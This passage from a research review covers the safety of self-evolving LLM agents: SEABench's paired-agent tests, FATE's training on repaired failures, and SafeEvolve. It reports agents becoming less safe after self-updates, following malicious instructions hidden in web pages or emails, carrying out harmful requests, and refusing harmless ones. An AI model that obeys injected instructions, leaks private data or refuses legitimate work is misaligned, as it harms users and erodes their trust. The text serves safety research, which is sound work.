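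Retrieving more experiences at a time made the agents less safe. Adding examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

### How SEABench attributes failures to self-evolution

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-evolving agent with one that couldn't change, because an agent that fails after changing itself might have failed anyway. The agents acted as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and other records. Each self-evolving agent could change one part of itself: its operating instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The model's weights stayed fixed.

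Each of the 48 sequences begins with ordinary tasks that encourage the agent to update itself. The researchers then turn off further updates and give both agents later tasks that test safety. They attribute a failure to self-evolution if it meets three conditions:

1. The evolved agent fails the safety test.
2. The paired agent, which never changed, passes the same test.
3. A judge model gives a score of at least 4 out of 5 for how well an earlier update explains the failure.

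One agent made a tool that could hide sensitive information but didn't by default. Such a tool can help with the current task and then expose private data in a later one.

Across all the tasks tried while searching for a final test set, evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and paired agents failed 833 (24.3%). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases, and only the paired agent failed in 242. On the final set, evolved agents failed 316 times out of 720 and paired agents never failed, but that contrast exaggerates the difference because the search deliberately favoured tasks where only the evolved agent failed.

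Even the 8-point difference may be larger than it would be in everyday use, because the search kept revising tasks to expose failures in the evolved agents. It is reasonable evidence that updates can cause harm, but it doesn't show how often they would in ordinary work. The judge's score is weaker evidence than the pairing because it depends on one model's explanation of what went wrong. Das and colleagues also note that their design attributes failures to self-evolution as a whole. To attribute them to a particular update, they would need a second agent that differed only in that update.

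The paired agent received no updates, so it isn't a frozen-data control either. In such a control, another agent could receive a fixed set of updates written in advance. This would show whether the harm comes from having such updates or from how an agent writes new ones in response to its own experience. Of these three studies of self-evolving agents, only the one by Zhao and colleagues compared frozen experience with experience that kept growing.

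### Repairing an agent's current failures

Self-evolution can also make agents safer. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, developed a method called FATE that trains an agent on corrected versions of its own failures. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model attempts a set of development tasks, and a verifier identifies the failures. These include following malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email, helping with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones.
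2. The same model sees each failed trajectory with the verifier's feedback and writes eight possible repairs.
3. The verifier scores every repair for security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusals, and valid use of tools.
4. A filter removes repairs that fall below minimum scores for the last three. It then drops any repair that another one matches or beats on all four scores and beats on at least one.
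5. The model trains on selected repairs by SFT, followed by a form of reinforcement learning related to GRPO.

The next round then uses the updated model's new failures. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on held-out tasks, in percent. The first two columns cover legitimate tasks that contain a hidden attack, and the last two cover harmful requests.

| Training | Attack succeeds | Legitimate task completed | Harmful request carried out | Harmful request properly refused |
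|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 | 15.6 |
| Longer ordinary training | 78.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 | 21.9 |
| SFT on the failures themselves | 83.4 | 10.8 | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| Own repairs, without verifier scores | 62.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Own repairs, chosen only for security | 55.2 | 28.6 | 14.1 | 70.3 |
| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 56.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |
| FATE without reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 36.1 | 17.2 | 75.0 |
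| FATE, two rounds | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 | 81.2 |

Yin and colleagues gave comparable methods the same starting model, development tasks, training budget and number of verifier calls. Longer training produced only a small gain, so extra updates alone don't explain FATE's results.

Training on the model's own repairs, without verifier scores, produced about 70% of FATE's reduction in successful attacks. Choosing repairs only for security prevented nearly as many attacks as FATE did, but the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks. The source of the repairs mattered less, since training on a stronger model's repairs gave an attack success rate only 2.8 points higher than FATE's and a task completion rate 4.8 points lower.

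Yin and colleagues also found that the agent kept getting safer over successive rounds, up to the five they tested. They attribute this to repairing the current model's failures, which change as it trains. But as with RSD, the extra data and updates in each round could explain part of the gain, because the study had no arm that trained for as long on repairs of only the initial model's failures. Adding that arm would allow a comparison between the frozen self-generated and refreshed arms of the four-arm design, with safety as the outcome.

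*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's own trajectories to improve both its weights and its harness. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks from 29.0% to 83.8% and slightly improved performance on harmless tasks.

FATE and Absolute-Zero both train on fresh data from the current model, but FATE made models safer and Absolute-Zero made them less safe. The likely reason is that FATE scores every repair for safety as well as usefulness, while Absolute-Zero rewards success on coding problems.

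### Which design answers which question

The table lists what researchers can learn about an unwanted behaviour from each design. "Seeded" means that researchers introduce the behaviour through examples, documents or prompts before the model trains on fresh rollouts.

| Question | Frozen examples written by others | Frozen rollouts from the initial model | Seeded, then refreshed | Refreshed without seeding |
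|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model learn it? | Yes, from the examples given | Only if the initial model already does it | Yes | Only if the model finds it |
| Will it arise unaided? | No | Only how often it occurs at the start | No, because the researchers supplied it | Yes, for that model, grader and set of tasks |
| Will it grow through feedback? | No | No, only the effect of one round of selection | Yes, once the model has started doing it | Yes, with tests at successive checkpoints |
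| Will it persist? | Yes, if later training tries to remove it | Yes, if later training tries to remove it | Yes, if testing continues after the peak | Yes, if testing continues after the peak |
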